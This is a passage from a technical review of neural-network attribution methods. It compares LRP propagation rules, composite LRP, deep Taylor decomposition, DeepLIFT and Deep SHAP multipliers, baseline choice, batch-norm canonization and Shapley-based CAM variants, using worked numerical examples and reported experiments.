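| γ | Root point | Relevance of the two inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (LRP-0) | (0, 0) | 6 and −2 |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.6) | 4.8 and −0.8 |
| towards infinity | towards (1, 1) | towards 4 and 0 |

The basic LRP rule and the standard form of deep Taylor decomposition are thus the two ends of one scale. Averaging their maps for this neuron gives 5 and −1, the same result as LRP-γ with γ = 2/3. These are also the neuron's Shapley values with a baseline of zero. But with inputs of 2 and 1, the matching γ is 1/2, so no fixed γ makes LRP give the Shapley values for all inputs. Samek and colleagues accordingly list none of the LRP rules under Shapley values for deep ReLU networks. Single-pixel occlusion, which agreed with all the other methods on linear models, fits neither the Shapley nor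 the Taylor framework for these networks.

### What averaging and multiplying do to the principles

The general formula also shows what happens when someone averages two maps, by simple algebra that is not part of the paper. Suppose that methods A and B satisfy all three principles at the same baseline. For each term of the Taylor series they give input $i$ the fractions $w_i^A$ and $w_i^B$. A weighted average of the two maps gives it

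$$w_i = \lambda w_i^A + (1-\lambda)\,w_i^B$$

If input $i$ does not appear in the term, both of its fractions are zero, and so is their average. Each method's fractions sum to 1 over all inputs, so the averaged fractions sum to λ + (1 − λ) = 1. The average also covers every term that both methods cover. It therefore satisfies all three principles, and the same argument works for any number of methods. For example, an equal average of integrated gradients and Shapley values assigns 11/30 of $x_1^2 x_2 x_3^2$ to $x_1$, 8/30 to $x_2$ and 11/30 to $x_3$.

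The argument fails if one component breaks a principle. In the study room, the plain average of Shapley values and occlusion is 4.33 for the book and 1.33 each for the desk and the lamp. These scores violate conservation because they sum to 7 instead of 5. Multiplying every score by 5/7 corrects the sum but still divides it wrongly between the effects, with 2.14 for the book's independent effect instead of 3, and 2.86 for the interaction effect instead of 2.

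It also fails, less noticeably, if the baselines differ. In the example from Sarpong and Commey, averaging over the two baselines gives ¼ and ¾. These still sum to 1, but only because the output is zero at both baselines. In general, the sum would be the output minus an average of the two baseline outputs. That can be a sensible target if chosen deliberately, as in the version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines, but it is a poor one if the baselines differ only because two software packages have different defaults.

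Averaging two methods that each break complete allocation can sometimes restore it. Occlusion hides one input while the rest stay visible, and counts each interaction in full for every member. The opposite procedure shows one input while the rest stay hidden, and records only independent effects. For the two eyes, occlusion gives 0 and 0 and the opposite procedure gives 1 and 1, so the average is the correct ½ and ½. This works whenever no interaction has more than two members, because the average gives each member half of every interaction, and half is the Shapley share of a two-way interaction. In the study room, which has a three-way interaction, the averages are 4, 1 and 1, which sum to 6 instead of 5.

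Multiplication carries no such guarantee, even when both methods satisfy all three principles. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both do, and they agree completely in the study room, but their product is 13.44 for the book and 0.44 each for the desk and the lamp, with a sum of 14.33. Doubling the network's output would quadruple the product. Two negative scores would give a positive one, so evidence against a class would appear as evidence for it. The product is also zero wherever either map is zero, so in the example of the two eyes, occlusion's zeros would delete the correct Shapley values. Taking the square root of the product restores the units but generally not the sum. A product can still be useful for showing where two maps overlap, but its values are not shares of the output.

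### Methods that do not divide an output

Deconvolution, inversion and logic rules are missing from the fourteen methods because they produce no shares to compare. Deng and colleagues cite a proof by Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) that deconvolution and guided backpropagation both essentially reconstruct part of the input, regardless of the network's output. An experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, summarised by Sarpong and Commey, is consistent with this: guided backpropagation produced similar-looking maps after the network's weights were replaced with random numbers. Deconvolution's calculation closely resembles that of LRP, since Samek and colleagues describe LRP-γ as a gradient with a bias towards positive values, an idea also found in deconvolution, but this does not mean that deconvolution satisfies conservation. If a hybrid multiplies deconvolution's pattern into an attribution map,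 the fine detail may come from the photograph alone.

Inversion returns an image whose pixel values are colours, not contributions, so adding them to relevance scores would be meaningless. A hybrid can therefore use inversion only in another role, such as supplying plausible content for a hidden region. This would change the framework's baseline, and therefore all the effects that the other method divides.

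In this framework, an interaction effect already has the form of a logic rule, such as "if desk, lamp and book are all present, add 2." Every heatmap loses this structure when it divides the effect among the objects. The formula 3.67 book + 0.67 desk + 0.67 lamp has the same Shapley map as the study-room classifier when all three objects are present, although its inputs do not interact. Without the book, the formula gives 1.33 and the classifier gives 0. No average of attribution maps for the one picture can recover this difference, but a rule can record it.

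## Mixing propagation rules within one backward pass

Composite LRP uses different redistribution rules for different layers within one backward pass, and deep Taylor decomposition is the theoretical basis for some of these rules.

### Six ways to divide the same relevance

LRP-ε is the basic rule, LRP-0, with a small constant in the denominator:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\varepsilon + \sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}}\,R_k$$

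LRP-αβ divides the positive and the negative contributions separately, then weights the two results:

$$R_j = \sum_k \left(\alpha\,\frac{(a_j w_{jk})^+}{\sum_{j'} (a_{j'} w_{j'k})^+} - \beta\,\frac{(a_j w_{jk})^-}{\sum_{j'} (a_{j'} w_{j'k})^-}\right) R_k, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

The version with α = 1 and β = 0, written α1β0, ignores negative contributions. LRP-γ favors positive weights by an adjustable amount and lies between LRP-0 and α1β0. The flat rule gives every connected input the same share, whatever its value or weight.

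In one example, a neuron without a bias has two inputs that contribute +6 and −4, so its activation is 2. It has a relevance of 2 to pass on.

| Rule | Relevance of the two inputs | Sum | Good at | Bad at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 6 and −4 | 2 | Following the function closely, with signs | Noisy in deep networks |
| LRP-ε, ε = 2 | 3 and −2 | 1 | Damping neurons with weak or contradictory inputs | Loses relevance |
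| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 3 and −1 | 2 | Smoother maps that keep some counter-evidence | Needs a value of γ for each layer |
| LRP-α2β1 | 4 and −2 | 2 | Keeping a fixed ratio of negative to positive relevance | Has no derivation from deep Taylor decomposition |
| LRP-α1β0 | 2 and 0 | 2 | Smooth maps, nothing to tune | Hides counter-evidence |
| Flat | 1 and 1 | 2 | Coarse maps that do not depend on pixel values | Loses detail |

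Setting ε = 2 makes the loss easy to see, but it is far larger than anyone would use in practice. Samek and colleagues used 0.001 in part of a network that answers questions about images. At that value, this neuron would lose only 0.05% of its relevance, while a neuron with an activation of 0.001 would lose half.

Deep Taylor decomposition accounts for the lost half. For LRP-ε, the reference point is the input multiplied by ε/(a + ε), where a is the neuron's activation. Here the factor is 2/(2 + 2) = ½, so at the reference point the contributions are 3 and −2 and the neuron's output is 1. A Taylor expansion divides only the difference between the output at the input and the output at the reference point, so 1 of the 2 units is not passed back.

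### Which rule goes in which layer

For a typical image classifier, Samek and colleagues recommend LRP-0 only at the very top, LRP-ε in the fully connected layers and perhaps the topmost convolutions, and LRP-γ or α1β0 in the convolutional layers below. The first layer needs its own rule because LRP-γ and LRP-αβ assume inputs that are zero or positive, and pixel values may be negative after preprocessing. The z^B rule uses a root point within the permitted range of pixel values. The w² rule distributes relevance in proportion to the squared weights and places no limit on the inputs.

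A second neuron shows why a layer's depth matters. Suppose the same two inputs each contribute +1 to it, so its activation is also 2. For one class, the first neuron receives 2 units of relevance and the second receives none, and for another class the reverse is true.

| Rule | Inputs when explaining the first class | Inputs when explaining the second class | Gap at the first input |
|---|---|---|---|
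| LRP-0 | 6 and −4 | 1 and 1 | 5 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 3 and −1 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| LRP-α1β0 | 2 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 1 |

The gap in the layer above was 2. If ten layers in a row divided relevance in these proportions, LRP-0 would multiply the gap by about 9,500 and α1β0 would shrink it by a factor of about 1,000. LRP-0 therefore keeps the classes apart, but it magnifies small accidental differences just as much, and they appear as noise. α1β0 suppresses the noise and the difference between classes together. (That γ = 1 leaves the gap unchanged is a coincidence of these numbers.)

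A composite uses LRP-0 or LRP-ε for the few layers at the top, where classes separate and little noise has built up, and a smoother rule for the many layers below. The composite can still show evidence against a class. If the fully connected layers give the first neuron a relevance of −2, α1β0 passes −2 to the input that excited it. But α1β0 drops the −4, so the map no longer shows that the second input inhibited the neuron. A composite with LRP-ε at the top also explains slightly less than the full score, because α1β0 conserves only the relevance that reaches it.

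### What the experiments measured

*Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner et al., 2020) tested composites that use LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and LRP-αβ in the convolutional layers, with α set to 1 or 2. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) describes the main result as an improvement over using α1β0 in all layers, because the composite map changed when the researchers explained a different class.

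The ranking can reverse on other networks. Samek and colleagues used α1β0 throughout the image part of their question-answering network because Osman and colleagues had found that it performed better than a composite. Samek and colleagues also suggest trying it first on any unfamiliar ReLU network, since it has no parameter to set.

The clearest numbers come from a task where the correct explanation is known. In *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff generated 65 × 65 pixel images containing circular and square frames, and trained a network on 450,000 of them to decide which kind of frame covered more area. The network had three convolutional and three fully connected layers, and correctly classified slightly more than 99% of 50,000 test images. Relative to a blank image, every pixel in a circular frame should count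 for "circles" and every pixel in a square frame should count against it. The researchers compared each explanation map with this ground truth in worked examples.

| Method | Correlation with the ground truth, approximately |
|---|---|
| Composite: LRP-0 above, α1β0 below | 0.8–0.9 |
| The same with the flat rule in the lowest layers | 0.7 |
| LRP-0 everywhere | 0.5–0.6 |
| Integrated gradients, Deep SHAP | 0.5–0.6 |
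| α1β0 everywhere (deep Taylor decomposition) | 0.1–0.2 |

Across many more images, the composite again did best and α1β0 worst. α1β0 found the frames but gave them all the same sign, because it passes the sign of the class score unchanged to the pixels. When the researchers explained a class with a negative score, all frames became negative, and deep Taylor decomposition, which is undefined for negative outputs, returned no map. LRP-0 mostly had the signs right, but its maps were noisy. On a second, deeper network that counted bands of water vapour in climate simulations, LRP-0's maps were too noisy to support any conclusion. That task has no ground truth, so the researchers could not use it to check the composite's accuracy.

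This is good evidence that a composite can outperform both of its parts, but the task favours it. The two kinds of frame occupy separate places, so a method only needs the right sign for each region, not for neighbouring pixels within it. The ground truth also assumes that the network uses every pixel of a frame, but the network might rely more on corners and edges.

The black background also helped. The researchers subtracted 1 from every pixel, which made the frames 0 and the background −1, and adjusted the first layer's biases to keep the predictions the same. The composite map then highlighted the outlines of the frames but assigned no relevance to their interiors, because a rule that multiplies weights by pixel values assigns none to a pixel of value zero. The version with the flat rule at the bottom gave nearly the same map as before the shift. It had scored lower on the original images,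 so which version is better depends on whether zero means "absent" in the data.

### Maps that ignore the later layers

Rules that pass on only positive relevance face a more basic objection. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) write each layer's division of relevance as a matrix, whose entries are all zero or positive under α1β0. They prove that, under mild conditions, a product of many such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every input into the same pattern multiplied by a single number. The relevance assigned at the top can then change only the strength of the final pattern, and the usual rescaling of heatmaps removes that difference. The shrinking gap between the two classes in the earlier example is a small case of this convergence.

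To measure the effect, they started the backward pass from two random sets of relevance values and recorded how similar their directions became during the pass, where 1 means identical. They tested a small six-layer network, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on 200 images. Every method they tested reached at least 0.99 except LRP-0, DeepLIFT and, on VGG-16, LRP-αβ with α = 5 and β = 4, whose maps were rather noisy. Even in the six-layer network, the median for α1β0 was above 0.999999. In one VGG-16 example, the α1β0 maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost indistinguishable, although the picture showed both animals. DeepLIFT avoids this convergence because its rule lets positive and negative relevance influence each other.

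Composite LRP only partly solved the problem. On VGG-16, which has three fully connected layers, the random starting values stayed different until the convolutional rule took over, then began to converge. When the researchers randomised the upper layers, the map changed mainly in how bright each region was, not in which details stood out. Sixt and Landgraf describe the result as a fixed fine pattern that the upper layers can rescale block by block, for instance on an 8 × 8 grid. This resembles an LRP map multiplied by a Grad-CAM map.

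On ResNet-50, the composite did not prevent convergence across the whole image. That network has one fully connected layer, and the averaging layer below it sends the same gradient to all positions of a 7 × 7 feature map. A few 3 × 3 filters can then mix relevance from the whole map. The gain from a composite therefore depends on the architecture.

Arras and colleagues (2022) defended LRP by reporting that α1β0 located the right objects in a question-answering task with known object positions, and suggested that convergence might matter only in extremely deep networks. Sixt and Landgraf repeated the experiment with a network of similar accuracy (93.47%) and compared 1,000 maps. Asking a different question moved the highlighted region, but explaining a wrong answer to the same question did not visibly change the map, so the maps did not explain why the network gave one answer and not another.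 Sixt and Landgraf attribute this result to the architecture, which combines the encoded question with the image features before the final layers, so the question affects the activations that α1β0 uses.

The other reply is that the randomisation test many critics rely on is flawed. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), who include several of LRP's developers, prove that the usual similarity measure gives its best scores to maps of pure noise, because two noisy maps never resemble each other. They also argue that a good map should stay partly the same when the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, the layers above cannot make the grass relevant, and strongly activated features are likely to remain influential even under random weights.

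In their own test, on 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions with blurred copies. Blurring the regions selected by several LRP variants and guided backpropagation lowered the class score more effectively than blurring those selected by the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients.

Binder and colleagues show that the amount of change after randomisation is a poor way to rank methods, and they accept it only as a yes-or-no test. Their argument does not explain the cat and spaniel result, where the network stayed intact and only the explained class changed. The occlusion results don't settle whether the maps are class-specific either, because ImageNet pictures mostly contain one main object, and a map can score well by highlighting the most conspicuous object regardless of class.

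*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that maps from modified backward passes represent the input information used in a decision, rather than scores of the inputs. This interpretation fits both sides' results. If it is right, the maps can still expose a network's reliance on a misleading background cue, as such methods have done in practice, but their values would not be shares of the class score, even where the rules conserve relevance.

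### Whether deep Taylor decomposition supports the rules

Samek and colleagues consider the link to deep Taylor decomposition one of LRP's strengths. They say the link holds for LRP-0, LRP-ε, LRP-γ, α1β0 and the two rules for the first layer, but not for the flat rule or LRP-αβ with other settings. Composite LRP relies on this link, which lets a user choose a suitable root point for each type of layer. Sixt and Landgraf dispute that the theory can support this use.

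Sixt and Landgraf's first argument concerns where the root points lie. Because a ReLU network is linear only within each region, a first-order expansion is exact only if the root point and the input share a region. They prove that expanding layer by layer does not enlarge the permitted region. They then computed the root points for an untrained three-layer network on 1,000 random inputs. For LRP-γ with γ = 1, only 38.70% of the root points had the same gradient as the input, as all of them should. In 13.85% of cases, the network's output was the same at the root point as at the input, so the step between them could not explain that output. A small random network is little guide to how large the errors are in VGG-16, but one counterexample is enough to show that the rules do not guarantee valid root points.

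The second argument is a dilemma about the root points. If they stay fixed when the input changes slightly, the procedure reduces to the gradient multiplied by the distance from the root point, which brings back the noisy gradient it was meant to avoid. If they move with the input, their rate of change enters the formula for the layer below. Because the theory hardly restricts that rate, a suitable choice of root points can produce any map. With smooth activation functions, the root points would no longer be confined to the linear regions, but each layer would add a higher-order derivative.

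The case for the theory depends on a simplified model in which a neuron's relevance equals its activation times a constant. Samek and colleagues defend that model for lower layers by writing out the supposed constant. The activations appear in it only inside two nested sums, which dilute the effect of changing any one of them. This makes the approximation plausible for small changes, but it does not answer Sixt and Landgraf's objection that the term is constant only while the root point stays in the input's linear region, and that nothing keeps it there.

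Deep Taylor decomposition is thus useful for deriving candidate rules, such as one that respects the range of pixel values, but it does not show that a particular composite is faithful. Choosing among candidates requires experiments like the one with the frames. Advice from LRP's developers already favours such experiments, but it also relies partly on taste. Sixt and Landgraf quote a 2019 overview that advises users to ask which kind of explanation people find most understandable, though a map chosen on that basis may be easy to read without being faithful.

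### Batch normalisation and skip connections

LRP relies on a regular sequence of layers, which is a problem in most networks since VGG because they add batch normalisation, which rescales and shifts the values in each feature map. After training, the scale and shift are fixed, so batch normalisation can be merged into the neighbouring convolution without changing the network's output. However, LRP produces different maps for the merged and unmerged versions.

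For example, suppose the neuron with contributions +6 and −4 feeds its output of 2 into a batch normalisation layer that adds 2 and receives a relevance of 4. If α1β0 is applied to that layer separately, half of the relevance goes to the added constant and the neuron's first input receives the other 2. If the constant is instead included in the neuron as a bias, the function is unchanged, but the positive contributions are now 6 and 2, so the first input receives 6/8 × 4 = 3.

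Network canonization removes this ambiguity by rewriting the network into a standard form with the same output. Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, give the formulas for common architectures. For a convolution with weights $w$ and bias $b$, followed by batch normalisation with mean $\mu$, variance $\sigma$, scale $s$, shift $t$ and a small stabilising constant $\eta$, the merged layer has

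$$w_{\text{new}} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{\sigma + \eta}}\,w, \qquad b_{\text{new}} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{\sigma + \eta}}\,(b - \mu) + t$$

This covers VGG, ResNet and EfficientNet. DenseNet is harder. Its skip connections send each block's output to all later blocks, and every block normalises the combined inputs before its ReLU and convolution, so no single earlier convolution can absorb the normalisation. Pahde and colleagues therefore move the ReLU ahead of the normalisation, set its threshold to the value that normalisation would turn into zero, and then merge the normalisation into the convolution that follows. When normalisation comes before a convolution, padding at the image border also makes the merged bias vary with position, which a standard convolutional layer cannot represent.

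Pahde and colleagues compared maps before and after canonization for faithfulness, robustness, simplicity, localisation and response to a change of class. Canonization generally helped on all the architectures they tested, though the effect varied by measure.

Merging the layers does not remove the skip connections of a ResNet. LRP divides the relevance between a skip path and a weighted path where they meet, and the larger share may bypass the weights. Binder and colleagues randomised one late convolution in ResNet-34 and found that the relevance on the weighted path changed greatly but the complete map hardly changed. The class scores before and after randomisation were also strongly correlated, so the stable map was correct in this case. LRP still does less well on such networks. In a 2020 comparison, Samek and colleagues found that it was more faithful on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, where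 the compressed files of its maps were also 60% larger. They attribute the difference in faithfulness to VGG-16's pooling layers, which suit relevance propagation better than the convolutions with larger steps that ResNet-50 uses to shrink its feature maps.

Canonization leaves the choice of rules open. Binder and colleagues applied LRP-γ to VGG-16 with γ decaying from 1.0 to 0.01 across the convolutional layers, the z^B rule at the pixels and LRP-0 in the fully connected layers. Pahde and colleagues propose to search for such settings automatically. Even three candidate values of γ for each of VGG-16's 13 convolutional layers give about 1.6 million combinations. The search also needs a score to maximise, and the available measures partly conflict, so a composite tuned for localisation may lose faithfulness. Readers can judge the resulting map only if they know the rule used in each layer.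 Sarpong and Commey list modified backward rules among the choices that lead to failed sanity checks when they go unreported.

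## Joining Shapley values with backpropagation and occlusion

Exact Shapley values divide a network's output fairly, but computing them for a photograph is infeasible. On a 14 × 14 grid of patches, it would take one run of the network for every subset of the 196 patches, which is 2¹⁹⁶, or about 10⁵⁹, runs. Occlusion takes 197 runs, and a backpropagation method takes about one forward and one backward pass. Several hybrids therefore use a backward pass to estimate Shapley values. Others keep the repeated runs but remove parts of an inner layer instead of parts of the image.

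### From gradients to multipliers

Most fast estimates of Shapley values for deep networks build on DeepLIFT, a method from *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* by Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017). DeepLIFT explains the difference between the network's output on an image and its output on a baseline. One runs the network on both and records how much each neuron's activation differs between the two runs, written Δ. Each connection then gets a multiplier, which is the contribution $C_{xy}$ of a lower neuron $x$ to the change in a higher neuron $y$, divided by the change in $x$:

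$$m_{xy} = \frac{C_{xy}}{\Delta x}$$

In a linear layer the multiplier is simply the weight. For ReLU, or any other function of a single input, the rescale rule sets it to $\Delta y / \Delta x$. A chain rule joins the layers:

$$m_{xz} = \sum_y m_{xy}\, m_{yz}$$

The method applies this rule from the class score down to the pixels. A pixel's score is its multiplier times its change from the baseline, and the scores add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the image and the baseline.

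A gradient is the slope at the image, while a multiplier is the average slope between a baseline and the image. The multiplier helps with the face detector $f = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, where the gradient and occlusion both give each eye a score of zero. Relative to a baseline without eyes, the sum inside the function rises by 2 and the output by 1, so the multiplier is ½. Each eye receives ½, its exact Shapley value, and the calculation takes only one backward pass.

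Multipliers also remove some sudden jumps in scores. When the input to a ReLU neuron with a bias of −10 rises from 9.9 to 10.1, its output rises from 0 to 0.1. The gradient × input score jumps from 0 to 10.1, while DeepLIFT gives the input a score of 0.1.

### How close Deep SHAP comes to the exact values

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values in a method called Deep SHAP. Deep SHAP splits the network into components small enough for exact Shapley values, divides each value by the change in the corresponding input to get a multiplier, and joins the multipliers with DeepLIFT's chain rule. Exact Shapley values are quick to compute for linear layers, max pooling and activation functions with one input.

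The gain is easiest to see in max pooling. With inputs of 5, 4 and 0 and a baseline of zero, a rule that credits only the largest input gives 5, 0 and 0. The Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0, because the two larger inputs share the first 4 units equally and the largest gets the remaining one. Lundberg and Lee gave 52 people this problem as a story about three men who earn money according to their highest score. The answers agreed much better with SHAP than with the other methods. This shows which division people find fair, but not what a convolutional network uses.

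ReLU has only one input, so Deep SHAP's multiplier for it equals the rescale rule's. The error comes from treating the weighted sum and the ReLU as separate components. An example is $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(2a - b)$ at $a = b = 1$, with a baseline of zero for both inputs.

| Method | Score of a | Score of b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT, rescale rule | 2 | −1 | 1 |
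| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel rule | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Occlusion | 1 | −1 | 0 |

If $a$ is added first, it raises the output by 2, and $b$ then lowers it by 1. If $b$ is added first, the output doesn't change, because ReLU turns −1 into 0, and $a$ then raises it by 1. The Shapley values average the contributions from these two orders. Under the rescale rule, the ReLU's multiplier is 1 because the weighted sum and the output both rise from 0 to 1, so the inputs keep their full linear contributions of 2 and −1. The rule does not account for the order in which $b$ comes first and has nothing to inhibit. Occlusion removes one input while keeping the other, and its scores sum to 0 although the output is 1.

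RevealCancel, the second rule that Shrikumar and colleagues propose, puts the positive contributions in one group and the negative ones in another. It computes exact Shapley values for the two groups and divides each group's value among its members in proportion to their contributions. The result is exact in the example because each group has one member. With more inputs it is approximate, but closer to the exact values than the rescale rule's result. For a ReLU neuron whose inputs contribute 3, 1 and −2, the exact values are 2.33, 0.83 and −1.17. RevealCancel gives 2.25, 0.75 and −1, and the rescale rule gives 3, 1 and −2.

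Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019), in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components*, confirmed this order on a slightly larger neuron, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + 100)$, with 100 random inputs between −1,000 and 1,000. A modified RevealCancel rule came much closer to the exact Shapley values than the rescale rule, and somewhat closer than the original RevealCancel. In principle, one could use more than two groups, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of groups.

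RevealCancel, the better approximation, also did better in early tests on handwritten digits. Shrikumar and colleagues used each method's scores to choose up to 20% of an image's pixels, then erased them to turn one digit into another, such as an 8 into a 3. On 1,000 images and a small convolutional network, erasing the pixels chosen with RevealCancel changed the network's relative scores for the two digits more than erasing those chosen with integrated gradients, gradient × input or guided backpropagation. Using the rescale rule on some layers made the result worse.

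On simulated DNA sequences, however, the best rule depended on the layer, as with composite LRP. The scores were least noisy with RevealCancel in the fully connected layer and the rescale rule in the convolutional layers. Shrikumar and colleagues suspect that a convolutional neuron that does not fire has often received only noise, to which RevealCancel still assigns importance.

The rescale rule is the common choice in practice. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, say that DeepSHAP relies on it. Jung and Oh (2021), in *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*, chose it because it only requires overriding the gradient operators. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) treats the choice of rule as a setting. A reader of a DeepSHAP map should therefore expect scores like 2 and −1 unless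 the software's documentation names another rule.

GradientSHAP replaces DeepLIFT with integrated gradients. It draws a random baseline and a random point on the line between that baseline and the image, computes the gradient there, and multiplies it by the difference between image and baseline. It then averages the results over many draws. As the number of draws grows, this average approaches integrated gradients averaged over the baselines, which is a different quantity from SHAP despite the method's name. Chen and colleagues point out that integrated gradients approaches the Aumann-Shapley value, a version of the Shapley value for players who can join by degrees. In the ReLU example, the gradient is (2, −1) all along the line from zero, so GradientSHAP gives 2 and −1 for any number of draws.

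### One baseline or a thousand

The original Deep SHAP used a single baseline, the average of the inputs. In 2019, Chen and colleagues proved that for nonlinear models this does not give the Shapley values for a set of baselines. The correct procedure is to compute the scores separately for each baseline and then average the scores:

$$\phi_i(x) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x^b \in D} \phi_i(x, x^b)$$

where $D$ is the set of baselines.

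The two procedures can give very different attributions for the ReLU neuron. Suppose the two baselines for $(a, b)$ are (1, 0) and (0, 2), where $\mathrm{ReLU}(2a - b)$ is 2 and 0. For the input (1, 1), the Shapley values of $a$ and $b$ are 0 and −1 against the first baseline and ½ and ½ against the second, so the averages are 0.25 and −0.25. Against the average baseline (0.5, 1), where the output is 0, the Shapley values are 1 and 0.

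Averaging the scores over many baselines also corrects the bias of a black baseline. In 2021, Chen and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and explained pictures of a black plane, a black horse and an ostrich. Dark pixels made up much of each object, but they received little credit with a black baseline and a large share with 1,000 random training images as baselines. Integrated gradients and sampled Shapley values showed the same bias, so it comes from the baseline and not from the backward pass. This evidence rests mainly on a few images and on the expectation that a black object's own pixels should matter.

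In another of their experiments, the empty centre of a handwritten zero received credit when they used the baseline images. It could not have received any with a blank baseline, which has the same value there as the image.

With many baselines, DeepLIFT loses much of the time it saves by using a backward pass, because its multipliers depend on the baseline and each baseline needs its own pass. A thousand backward passes take longer than the 197 forward runs of occlusion on the 14 × 14 grid, although they score individual pixels.

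The choice of baselines also determines what the scores explain. The 2021 paper illustrates this with a model that predicts mortality from health records. When a 74-year-old man was compared with the general population, his age and sex were the main reasons for his predicted risk. When he was compared with other older men, his sex no longer mattered, his age mattered less and his physical activity mattered much more. Similarly, for an image classifier, using random photographs as baselines could explain why the network found a dog at all, while using photographs of similar animals could explain why it chose one breed over another.

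The same paper generalises Deep SHAP from networks to any chain of models. Suppose that intermediate feature $k$ has the score $\psi_k$ and differs from its baseline value by $\Delta h_k$, of which an exact or approximate method assigns $\phi_{jk}$ to the earlier feature $j$. Then

$$\psi_j = \sum_k \frac{\phi_{jk}}{\Delta h_k}\,\psi_k$$

If the method used for each model conserves its output difference, the whole chain does too. One can thus combine DeepLIFT for a convolutional network with an exact Shapley method for decision trees that take the network's features as input.

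Chen and colleagues tested DeepSHAP, one such pairing, on images of handwritten zeros. It was about ten times faster than sampling methods that used 100,000 samples per image. Erasing the top 10% of positive or negative pixels identified by DeepSHAP changed the prediction more than erasing those identified by Kernel SHAP, and about as much as erasing those identified by IME, another way of sampling Shapley values. This suggests that an exactly computed approximation of Shapley values can be better than a noisy estimate of the true values.

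### Removing feature maps instead of patches

The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 feature maps. Ablation-CAM, which Desai and Ramaswamy (2020) introduced in *Ablation-CAM*, finds their weights by occlusion, as the relative fall in the class score when one sets a single map to zero:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{y^c - y^c_{\setminus k}}{y^c}$$

Here $y^c_{\setminus k}$ is the score of class $c$ without feature map $k$. *CF-CAM* (2025) notes that this takes one more forward pass than there are feature maps, or 513 for VGG-16. That count overstates the work if the program stores the feature maps, because only the layers above them have to run again. In VGG-16, those are three fully connected layers with about 124 million multiplications, less than 1% of a complete run. All 512 repetitions together then take about as much computation as four complete runs.

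Jung and Oh replaced this occlusion with Shapley values. Their SHAP-CAM treats the feature maps as players, restores them in random orders and averages the rise in the class score that each map produces. Their faster LIFT-CAM estimates the same values with one DeepLIFT pass from the class score back to the last convolutional layer. DeepLIFT accumulates error as it passes through nonlinear layers, but there are few or none between these two points. In ResNets the layers between them are all linear, so LIFT-CAM gives the exact Shapley values.

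They compared the weights on 500 images with a near-exact reference, computed by running SHAP-CAM with 10,000 random orders, and tested the heatmaps on 1,000 images. The table shows their results for VGG-16 on ImageNet. "Increase" is the percentage of images whose class probability rises when the heatmap masks the rest of the image. "Drop" is the average fall in that probability, and "deletion drop" is the fall when the mask hides the highlighted region instead.

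| Method | Passes per image | Cosine similarity to reference | Increase (higher is better) | Drop (lower is better) | Deletion drop (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0.489 | 24.0% | 31.89% | 30.60% |
| Ablation-CAM | 513 forward | 0.972 | 24.1% | 29.41% | 32.52% |
| LIFT-CAM | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0.980 | 25.2% | 29.15% | 32.95% |
| SHAP-CAM, 100 orders | About 51,000 forward | – | 26.4% | 27.48% | 33.03% |

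Better estimates of the Shapley values went with better heatmaps, but the improvements were small. On ImageNet, LIFT-CAM beat Ablation-CAM on the "increase" measure by 11 images in 1,000. The gap was larger on PASCAL VOC, a smaller photo collection, where the drop was 17.15% for LIFT-CAM, 25.49% for Ablation-CAM and 30.73% for Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM's weights have low similarity to the Shapley values partly because they are slopes, whereas a Shapley value depends on both the slope and the strength of the feature map.

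This difference has a drawback for the Shapley version. Suppose a network has two feature maps with two positions each. The first map has the values 2 and 0, the second has 0 and 1, and the class score is the sum of all four values. The Shapley values of the maps are 2 and 1, which sum to the class score of 3. But the heatmap multiplies each map by its weight, which gives the positions 2 × 2 = 4 and 1 × 1 = 1, so the first position appears four times as important as the second although it contributed only twice as much. Grad-CAM gives both maps a weight of 1, so the positions get the correct values of 2 and 1. Conservation holds for the weights of SHAP-CAM and LIFT-CAM but not for their heatmaps.

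*Shap-CAM* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a method with nearly the same name, avoids this step by treating the positions in the last layer as players, so the Shapley values themselves form the heatmap. It hides a position by replacing the values there with the average of the whole feature map. VGG-16 has 14 × 14 positions, so an estimate with 10,000 random orders takes about two million runs of the upper layers. Even if the program skips the convolutions, this takes as much computation as about 16,000 complete runs of the network.

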